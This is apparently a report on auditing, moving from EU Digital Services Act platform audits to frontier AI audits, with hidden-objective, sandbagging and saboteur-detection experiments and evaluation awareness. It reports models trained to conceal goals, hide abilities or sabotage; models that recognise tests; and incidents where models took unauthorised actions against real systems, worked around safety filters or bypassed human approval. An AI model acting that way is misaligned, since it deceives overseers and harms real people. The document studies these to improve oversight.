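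KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counted the conclusions in both rounds. KPMG sells these audits, but anyone can check its counts against the public reports. Positive conclusions rose from 72 to 79 percent, positive conclusions with comments fell from 17 to 15 percent, and negative ones fell from 11 to 6 percent. These shares add up to 100 percent, so they appear to exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. Such duties made up 17 to 20 percent of the total at Zalando, Facebook and Instagram. Zalando's auditor lacked sufficient evidence, while the main reason at Facebook and Instagram was that the Commission was investigating.

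The overall opinions look far worse, because a single failure is enough to make one negative. In the second round, 19 of 23 services received a negative opinion, and only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one. A reader who sees only the overall opinion can't tell whether a platform failed one obligation or many.

The conclusions on individual duties are more informative. In the second round, auditors judged the broad duties very differently from a narrow one:

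| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how the service's design affects them (Article 34(2)) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Tell people promptly what was decided about content they reported, and how to appeal (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

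Companies were almost five times as likely to fail the duty to notify people as the duty to reduce systemic risks. They may actually be worse at sending notices, since a large platform handles a vast number of reports and any backlog breaks the rule. But a late notice is also much easier to prove than a failure to do enough to protect an election. The many comments on Articles 34 and 35 reflect what KPMG called their "broad and subjective interpretation".

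Trends from year to year are also hard to interpret. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in the first round, but had the highest share of them in the second. The counting method may explain part of this change. Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG copied it to every duty within that article, so one failure could count several times.

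### How auditors managed without criteria

In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, written for the DSA Observatory, Albert (2025) reviews all nineteen first-round reports and finds that auditors dealt with the vagueness of Articles 34 and 35 by checking procedure. They asked whether the company had documented a process for assessing risks, linked each risk to a countermeasure, and met the law's formal requirements in its paperwork. They said much less about whether the countermeasures worked.

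For example, a company must carry out an extra risk assessment before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on systemic risks. To find a breach, an auditor would have to decide how large an impact is critical and identify a feature that met that threshold. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search instead recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out such an assessment. Albert concludes that this approach leaves platforms largely responsible for defining the standards by which auditors judge them.

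YouTube's first audit report (Google, 2024) lists "management's determinations of compliance" for each duty. Financial audits also start from managers' own statements, but those managers have to follow accounting principles that someone else wrote. A platform's managers decide for themselves what a diligent risk assessment involves before declaring that they have done one.

Audits were inconsistent even for narrower duties. Platforms must let users declare that a post is advertising, a rule aimed at paid influencers. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared the audit reports on eight platforms and found that all eight platforms passed, although the auditors interpreted the duty differently and some tested it more rigorously than others. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined nineteen reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the companies' transparency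 data. Readers often can't tell how well an auditor tested a duty, because some reports describe their methods less fully than others.

Auditors also declined to judge some duties. EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong to an industry coalition, the European Contact Group, which advised auditors in many cases to withhold a conclusion on any duty that the Commission was already investigating. In the first round, auditors therefore gave no conclusion on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The group explained that the Commission may hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

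The stated reason is weak because other people nearly always hold some evidence that an auditor lacks, and the regulation requires only that the auditor's own evidence be sufficient. FTI did judge the duties under investigation at X, and noted that its report did not prejudge the Commission's proceedings.

In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to properly assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods on its marketplace (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). AliExpress replied that it had invested substantial resources in risk assessment (Fortune, 2026). KPMG, the company's first auditor, had given no conclusion on these duties to assess and reduce risk. An audit is supposed to give the public and the regulator early warning, but this one gave none on the issue that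 mattered most.

### The auditor and the Commission on X's advertising archive

In X's case, the auditor's findings can be compared directly with the regulator's. Article 39 requires large platforms to keep a public archive of the advertisements they have shown, with a "searchable and reliable" tool for exploring it. Researchers use such archives to find scams and covert political campaigns. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, reported in August 2024 that X complied with the duty to provide the archive, and that the archive held the required information, including the content of each advertisement. FTI added that the search tool might be impractical for users and recommended improvements.

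In December 2025 the European Commission decided that X had broken Article 39. According to the *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), X's advertisement archive did not contain the content of the advertisements, and X did not keep the information for the required year after an advertisement last ran. Most searches covered only one advertiser in one country at a time. A deliberate delay made each report take 200 seconds, and the Commission got the same results in 15 seconds when it bypassed the delay.

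The Commission also relied on an outside test of whether the archive was complete. A French researcher had collected 31,362 advertisements that X showed to 151 users in France between September 2023 and April 2024, and searched the archive for two samples of them. The first sample came from 20 large advertisers. One advertiser was missing from the archive, and only 52.2 percent of the others' 11,045 advertisements were there. The second was a random sample of 250 advertisements, of which 58 percent were in the archive. X argued that other studies confirmed the archive's accuracy, but the Commission preferred the French one because of its method and large sample.

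The auditor, FTI, had noticed several of the same problems as the Commission. It wrote that the search output was "overly challenging for the average user" and reported that it could not get the archive's programming interface to work. The Commission quoted both remarks as evidence against X. FTI and the Commission disagreed mainly about how bad a search tool must be before it breaks the law, since FTI treated an impractical tool as grounds for advice and the Commission treated it as a breach.

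Better evidence might have settled whether the archive was complete. An auditor with the access that the regulation grants could compare the archive with X's own records of every advertisement it had sold, which would be a stronger test than observing 151 users.

The gap is different for Article 25, which bans interface designs that deceive or manipulate users. FTI criticised X for having no established, repeatable process for spotting such designs, while the Commission ruled that one particular design, the blue "verified" checkmark, was deceptive. The Commission fined X €120 million for both breaches and a third concerning researchers' access to data.

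In its defence, X had cited the audit's conclusions, the Commission's alleged failure to give guidance, and the similar limits of other platforms' archives. None of these arguments succeeded, the last because a company can't excuse its own breach by pointing to someone else's. This matters for auditors too, because they may be tempted to use common industry practice as their criteria when the law provides none.

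### Who ends up defining the practice

Before any audit reports appeared, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, predicted that technology companies and traditional audit firms would shape what algorithmic auditing means in practice. Researchers had spent years developing ambitious ways to test algorithms from the outside. The paper warned that accounting firms would eliminate these methods by standardising audits, or weaken them through subcontracting and tight deadlines.

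The first two rounds support much of this. Accounting firms dominated the market, preferred to check documents, and agreed among themselves when to stay silent. X's conduct is further evidence. Its first auditor, FTI, was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. Among other things, FTI found that X had not properly assessed the risks of its recommendation algorithms. It also found that X treated its policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people purely as a safeguard, although the policy could also create risk. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on its systemic-risk duties, citing the Commission's investigation and legal uncertainty. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, and BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

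KPMG's figures for the second round show that every conclusion X received on an individual duty was positive, with or without comments. X's auditor, BDO, still gave a negative overall opinion because so many investigations were open. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram responded to the same problem by giving no overall opinion. Under a settled auditing standard, each firm would not decide for itself how open investigations affect the overall opinion.

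Companies can legally change auditors, and some audit systems require them to, so that auditors stay independent. But a company allowed to choose its next auditor can look for one whose policy is to disclose less.

Vague criteria seem to explain at least as much of the accounting firms' caution as their commercial interests do. In the first round, every service except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact (2026), a magazine with contributors from KPMG. These firms regularly fail paying clients when the law gives them something definite to measure. FTI, which was willing to be harsh, also based many of its criticisms on missing procedures. Vague criteria and commercial interests work together, however, because a vague rule gives an auditor little protection in a dispute with a client.

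The Commission's rules partly address the critics' concerns. They require the auditor to design its methods without influence from the company, and they set specific questions for Articles 34 and 35 because those duties are new. They also treat the audit as one of several sources of information for the regulator, so the Commission can still find a breach after a lenient audit, as it did with X. But this protects the public only when the Commission investigates, which can take years. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and took two years to decide on the simpler duties. By then, it had still not ruled on X's handling of systemic risk, on which FTI had published its conclusions in 2024.

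On the auditors' side, KPMG argues that the open wording of Articles 34 and 35 calls for more guidance. Guidance would suit audit firms because it lowers their legal risk, but one would also expect a profession used to detailed rules to ask for it. An auditor who invents a threshold for acceptable harm to elections is making a political decision without a democratic mandate.

### Where criteria have begun to appear

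The third round, which companies were still publishing in December 2026, shows how a broad duty can become easier to audit. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on protecting children online. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most companies now compare their practices with the guidelines. Snapchat, for example, added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks.

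Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and failed it on the protection of children. But FTI had also failed Pornhub on this duty the year before, when auditors had not yet adopted the guidelines as their main benchmark. An assertive auditor may therefore reach a conclusion without guidelines, although they help a more cautious one.

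Regulators are adding other reference points. In July 2026 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, published their second yearly report on common systemic risks and ways to reduce them (Digital Policy Alert, *European Board for Digital Services and European Commission released second report*, 2026). Auditors have to take these reports into account. Each fine also clarifies what the law requires, although the first companies to break it are fined before they have that guidance.

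The European experience suggests that auditors can produce useful findings about a new and broad duty before the criteria are settled, provided they report facts as well as verdicts. FTI's verdict on the advertising archive was not upheld, but its description of the search tool was accurate and the Commission used it, whereas a verdict of "positive" alone would have been useless. The requirement for reasonable assurance looks premature. Auditors must have high confidence that a company has complied with a duty whose meaning is still unclear, and the easiest way to reach that confidence is to redefine the duty as a matter of paperwork.

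Companies still largely decide which risks to describe. According to Scott and Jahangir, X acknowledged in its 2026 risk assessment that AI features make it cheaper to produce sexual images of real people, but discussed this mostly as a problem of content made elsewhere. At the time, X was under investigation over such images made by its own chatbot, Grok.

### The first frontier AI product under these rules

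The regime now applies directly to a frontier developer. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and the extra duties apply by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The first audit period starts then, and the auditor has up to a year to finish, so the first report is due around January 2028.

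*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that the audits will cover that function. An auditor could examine whether its answers spread illegal content or mislead voters. An audit of a search engine largely leaves out the theft of a model's weights and a model's behaviour inside OpenAI before release. The EU deals with the models themselves under separate rules and a code of practice.

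A yearly audit also suits ChatGPT poorly, because OpenAI may replace the underlying model several times before the first report appears. The auditor will have a legal right to all the data the audit requires, though. For a search engine, that might mean logs, test accounts and interviews with engineers. An auditor may need to examine the internals of a frontier model to judge what it might do in situations nobody has seen yet.

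## What auditors can find with different access: the hidden-objective experiment

Some auditors may only be able to chat with a model, while others can examine the numbers inside it and read the developer's records. Researchers can measure how much this access matters by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether auditors with different access find it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an influential experiment of this kind in 2025. Later experiments used more models, included some without planted flaws, and often used AI auditors instead of humans.

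### Four kinds of access

The labels black-box, grey-box and white-box come from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, applied them to AI and added a fourth, outside-the-box. To see how they differ, suppose an auditor suspects that a model gives conservatives and liberals the answers each would like to hear.

An auditor with black-box access can pose as one kind of user and then the other, and compare the replies. Any pandering that appears is real, but finding none proves little because no auditor can try every question. A developer that knows the questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the fault. The auditor also can't tell whether a safe reply comes from the model or from a separate filter around it.

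Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internal workings, often the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word. The auditor can then see whether the model nearly gave a different answer without repeating the question hundreds of times.

White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text. The auditor could test whether the activations reveal the user's politics. If a program designed to find this information fails, the model probably has no basis for pandering, and that failure is better evidence than a set of even-handed replies. The auditor can also compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output, and use them to search systematically for harmful inputs. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further,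 which can show whether the developer removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model not to display it.

Outside-the-box access gives auditors material surrounding the model, such as training data, code, documents and internal test results. Company records might show that a narrow group of people supplied the model's training examples, which would suggest particular biases to test for. The developer's code can also save an auditor weeks of work finding good settings for fine-tuning the model.

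When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside auditors of the leading models had, as far as the public knew, only black-box access and a few documents. Some of the paper's authors worked for Apollo Research, which tests models for developers and benefits from wider access. Their central argument is still hard to dispute, since auditors with white-box access can use every black-box method and others as well. But the argument doesn't show how much more they will find.

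### Searching for a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) proposed testing auditors with a game. A red team trains a model to have a particular flaw, and auditors who don't know what it is try to identify it. Because the red team knows the flaw, it can check whether the auditors found it. When a real audit finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the model has no flaw or the auditors missed it.

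The flaw in this case was a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing what the scorer intended. The red team also trained the model to conceal the objective, so auditors couldn't find it just by asking. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective.

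The experiment introduced a method in which the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. Developers train a model to behave in a certain way as the assistant, so when it writes as the user it may produce information that it wouldn't give as the assistant. Another method gives the model plain text to continue, without the chat format. Neither method requires access to the model's internals, but an ordinary chat window doesn't allow either, so "black-box" access covers quite different degrees of control.

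Three of the four teams found the concealed objective, which shows that people can do it. But four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, especially since auditors differ in skill, and all four examined the same model. Repeating the game would require new experts each time, because anyone who has learned the answer can't play again.

Anthropic avoided this difficulty by having AI agents play the game, since each new run starts without memory of the last. Its July 2025 paper, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something an investigator can read. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the figure rose to 42 percent.

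The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. They correspond to white-box and outside-the-box access, so this result supports Casper and colleagues. A single agent failed to find the objective in 87 percent of attempts, which matters just as much for an auditor.

These rates may not hold for human auditors or other models. The agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and they sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways that a person would not. Anthropic had also used the same game to develop the agents, which may have raised their scores.

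### Fifty-six altered models

Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools on a much larger set of flaws. They trained versions of Llama 3.3, a model whose weights are public, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations on AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour in some models with sample conversations that displayed it and in others with invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method. Training one model for each combination produced 56 models.

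Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on documents initially confessed in response to about 51 percent of test prompts, but to about 2 percent after the stricter training against confession.

The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the altered model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool, ending each attempt with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

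| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Plain text for the model to continue, with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
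| Altering activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper was a second AI model that wrote a wide range of prompts for the investigator. Without it, the same three techniques scored between 34.5 and 35.0 percent, no better than chat alone. The investigator often failed to use the tools it had, and never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

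White-box tools helped only on the easier models, those trained on documents with the milder method of discouraging confession. On these, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made little difference on models trained on conversations with the milder method, and slightly reduced success on all the models trained with the stricter method. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

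The individual cases help explain these averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator identified this in one of 16 attempts. The investigator succeeded in eight attempts with a tool that sorts the model's internal activity into recognisable topics, which pointed to AI governance, and in 15 with each of two black-box techniques that used a helper. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool exposed it. But when the investigator had the model write users' messages, many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then made the same claim and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the researchers had trained the model.

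White-box tools can also mislead. The attempt to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions. In another case, a tool showed activity related to programming competitions in a model that cheats on impossible coding problems. Despite this good clue, the investigator asked only generic questions about puzzles and code.

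These results undermine the assumption that white-box access automatically produces a better audit, but they don't show that such access is unnecessary. The investigator was an AI agent with modest capabilities, and a more capable agent or a human expert might have used the same evidence better. Sheshadri and colleagues also had to filter the internal data repeatedly before the agent could use it. The planted behaviours came from narrow extra training, which can leave unusually clear traces inside a model, so flaws that arise by accident may be harder to find.

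The scoring was also generous. Every model had a hidden objective, and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A real audit would be unusable if nine of its ten accusations against a developer were false.

### Adding innocent models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did penalise false accusations. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test, and it matters because developers use test scores to decide which safeguards a model needs. The researchers came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI, and Anthropic. Their red team trained five models. Two sandbagged on certain tests, while the other three performed honestly but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

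An auditing team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to read test records, try different prompts and examine activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three that were not sandbagging. They then had another 80 person-hours with the same models and could also fine-tune them. This time they classified two correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

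Fine-tuning was nevertheless the most useful method. Training on one correct worked example from a test was enough to bring out the full ability of every sandbagging model, and it exposed the one the team had missed. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been. An auditor can still use the higher score to judge how capable a model is, but needs other evidence to determine whether the model concealed its ability.

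The red team trained its models specifically to fool auditors, as a dishonest developer might. Sandbagging that arises by accident could be easier or harder to detect. In a practice round with simpler models, black-box methods mostly worked within 40 person-hours. The experiment had one auditing team and ten models in all, too few to establish how often these methods fail in general.

Auditors did much better against models that made no effort to hide. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two that had not been trained to do so. A researcher who performs this role in Anthropic's real audits correctly classified all five within two hours, with help from an automated auditor that had generated about 2,100 test conversations.

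The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its records contained clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but the system lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of conversations. The human auditor found it by reading the most suspicious conversations in full. A developer that gave an outside auditor only the summaries could unintentionally conceal two saboteurs.

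The saboteurs also misbehaved mainly in tasks resembling Anthropic's internal work, and the company knew what that work looked like. An outsider would need the developer's help to build equally realistic tests. But the saboteurs sometimes damaged unrelated coding projects, which made them easier to catch.

### Why developers restrict access

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, wants outside assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary" and to prove that they can protect sensitive material before receiving any. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, favour wider access but accept that developers have reasons for caution.

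Theft of the weights is the most serious concern, but an auditor may be able to learn a good deal about them without a copy. Researchers have shown that the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and parts of its design, and activations and gradients can reveal more. Evaluators who work for several developers might also unintentionally carry trade secrets from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk, since developers regularly recruit from their competitors.

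Some of the information is itself hazardous. Auditors often need a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, because refusals can hide what the model can do. But a malicious evaluator could use that version to plan a cyberattack. Records of internal tests may also describe pathogens or ways around the developer's safeguards.

Tests can also cause harm when nothing leaks. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had reached real systems on the internet during cybersecurity tests by two outside organisations. Staff at Irregular, a security company, had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. A fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real site. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access to make their test realistic, and had disabled some safeguards to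 measure the model's underlying ability. The model then used outside accounts and services that the testers had not authorised. OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests for lowered safeguards. These incidents are a reason to isolate and monitor high-risk tests more carefully, but neither involved an evaluator stealing weights or trade secrets.

Developers also have self-interested reasons to refuse access. Casper and colleagues point out that a thorough audit could expose poor performance or careless risk management, along with the company's resulting legal liability. Reviews also take staff time and can delay a release. If a developer says only that access would be "insecure", an auditor can't easily tell the real reason.

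### Safeguards that allow deeper access

Auditors can analyse a model's internals without having a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues describe a secure interface through which the auditor sends an analysis program to the developer's servers, where the weights remain, and receives the results. Alternatively, the auditor can design tests on a mock model for the developer to run on the real one. Deciding which results are safe to release is difficult because, even if a few of the weights reveal almost nothing, an apparently harmless calculation based on them could allow someone to reconstruct many more. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

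On-site review avoids some of these problems. The auditor works in a secure room at the developer's premises, uses the developer's machines, and can explore the model more freely than through an interface. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear facilities on similar terms. Charnock and colleagues add safeguards from other industries, including background checks, escorts, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of every file an auditor opens.

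Auditors can also sign confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. These should protect model weights and trade secrets without preventing the auditor from reporting a fault. HireVue showed the danger of such agreements in the hiring industry when it made people sign one before they could read its audit.

Another proposal is to split the work so that no single person sees everything. For example, a biologist might read the records about pathogens while another specialist examines the activations. This limits what any one person could leak, but it may make the audit worse, because investigators in the experiments succeeded by following clues from one kind of evidence to another, such as by using internal activity to decide what to ask. At least one senior auditor probably needs to see all the findings, if not all the raw material.

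Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers can probably manage the security risks with such measures. Their evidence comes mostly from other industries, and they acknowledge that some of the cryptographic methods are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use on large models. On-site review needs no new technology, so it is currently the most practical way to give auditors the deepest access.

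### What auditors should disclose about their access

Casper and colleagues argue that interpreting an audit requires knowing what access the auditor had and which methods they used. The usual labels for access don't convey this, because researchers define them differently. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning a model on examples the auditor chooses as white-box access, Charnock and colleagues classify it as grey-box, and Brundage and colleagues classify it as outside-the-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, defines grey-box access as access to logs and prompts but not to the model's internals.

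Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels, each of which pairs a depth of access to the model with an amount of information about it. These would make a useful summary, but an auditor with full access to the weights and almost no documents would not fit any of them. A standard should therefore require an itemised account that covers at least the following:

- The exact version of the model, whether it is the one the developer released, and which safeguards were active during the tests.
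- Everything the auditor could do with the model, such as reading its intermediate reasoning, viewing probabilities or activations, and fine-tuning it.
- The documents, data and staff the auditor could consult, and whether the developer supplied original test records or only summaries.
- The working time and computing budget. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with two Claude models in 2025.
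- Any access that the auditor requested and the developer refused, with the reason given.
- How well the auditor's methods, including any AI agents, have detected planted flaws and avoided false accusations.

Developers already accept part of this list. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports describe the system tested, the tools, the budget and the methods used to draw out the model's abilities. It cites a cybersecurity test in which increasing the computing budget tenfold improved performance by up to 59 percent, so a reader who doesn't know the budget could misjudge the result. But OpenAI's list doesn't include refused requests, and it allows exceptions for security and confidentiality. An auditor could respect those exceptions by naming the type of material withheld without revealing what it contains, much as FTI recorded that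 X had withheld evidence as commercially or legally privileged.

Auditors should conclude only what their access supports. ABC Company's auditor might have had to withhold an opinion without the shipping records. Similarly, an AI auditor who could only chat with a model can report finding no hidden objective in those conversations, but should not state that the model has none.

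## Test results as audit evidence: rare failures and models that recognise tests

Auditors rarely examine everything, whatever access they have. ABC Company's auditor might pick 300 dollars at random from its $100 million of garden furniture sales and trace each to the sale it came from. If all 300 are in order, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the total is wrong. One percent is $1 million, the smallest error that could sway ABC's lender, so the sample is large enough. Sampling also works for a hiring tool. If the tool advances 20 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen women, its true selection rate for women is very likely between 17.5 and 22.5 percent.

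Modest samples can estimate totals and averages like these well. Showing that a frontier model almost never fails catastrophically takes far more tests. Test results are also good evidence about real use only if the model behaves the same way in both, and some models now recognise tests and may behave differently in them.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose that a model fails in a proportion *p* of its uses. The chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result, the auditor sets this chance at 5 percent and solves for *p*:

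**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After *n* clean tests, the auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. For a model with 100 million uses a day, this gives:

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
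| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but an auditor can't tell that from the clean tests alone. Someone also has to grade three million answers. If an AI grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, it will raise about 3,000 false alarms while looking for perhaps three real failures.

Near-copies of one test add little, because only independent tests count in the formula. When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document that reports its test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes an automated audit of about 4,100 investigations. The investigations started from about 2,100 sets of instructions, and two AI investigators each tried most of these sets once. If every investigation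 had found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 1,400 if each investigation counts as a test, or 1 in 700 if each set of instructions does.

Anthropic also monitored the model while its own staff used it. In fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses, the model did things such as work around a safety filter or launch helper programs with permission checks switched off. At that rate, a random sample of 4,100 responses would have at least a 66 percent chance of containing none of this behavior.

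The automated audit did pick up a related fault, a slight tendency to bypass steps that need human approval, because its scenarios are designed to provoke failures. Such stress tests are much better than random samples at showing whether a failure is possible, but they can't show how often it happens in ordinary use, so an auditor needs both.

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. In June 2026 Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5 ahead of most earlier Claude models in tests of its behaviour. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported on 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of these runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. A failure can therefore be common in one setting but rare or absent in thousands of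 tests in other settings. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It also added new test scenarios.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

An auditor can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. Models choose their words partly at random, so a question that the model refuses in one test might still produce a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the question's elicitation probability. They measure it for every question in a small test set, then forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

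The forecast relies on a regularity. If *p* is the elicitation probability of the worst question, −ln *p* tends to shrink by the same factor whenever the number of questions grows tenfold. With invented figures in which it halves each time:

| Questions | −ln *p* for the worst question | Chance that the worst question works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
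| 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 1 in 7 |

An auditor who asked 1,000 questions once each would probably see no failure. But the trend suggests that 100,000 similar questions would include one that produces a failure about once in seven attempts. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten most dangerous questions in the test set.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent were that accurate. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the worse mistake because they could lead a developer to release an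 unsafe model.

A factor of ten is a wide margin of error. The researchers also checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in scale, while going from 1,000 tests to 100 million daily uses is a hundred-thousandfold increase. They expect the trend to continue, but they assume that future questions will resemble the test questions, and real attackers change their approach when an attempt fails. An alarming forecast is therefore a good reason to fix a model before release, but a reassuring one is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

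The method also requires more than chat access. In most of the experiments, the researchers read the probability of a specific dangerous sentence directly from the model, which requires grey-box access. When they sampled whole answers instead, they needed at least 100 answers for each of 10,000 questions.

In theory, a model could exploit the difference in scale by misbehaving so rarely that tests miss it. Anthropic checked whether Mythos 5.1 could act at a chosen low rate by telling it to do something harmless, such as using a certain variable name, 1 percent of the time. When the prompt supplied a random code or a procedure for making one, the model took the action, but less often than instructed. When it had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 attempts. No other model tested this way succeeded either, so this strategy seems out of reach for now.

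### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In October 2025 it led Anthropic to withhold the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a system card passage that Willison (2025) quotes. The tests used extreme scenarios meant to draw the model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a financial crime. In all three, the model often remarked that the situation looked like a test. Because every test was a variation on one of these scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised them when it did not say so, and did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations.

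Researchers can't detect unspoken awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, so they also examine its activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models with public weights, using real user conversations and standard tests. Researchers can compare a model's activations in the two settings to find a pattern that indicates a test. They can then strengthen or weaken this pattern while the model is running, which is called steering, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

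Measured test awareness has risen in Anthropic's recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported that in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that awareness was highest in scenarios about resisting shutdown or acting with great autonomy, where a reliable result matters most.

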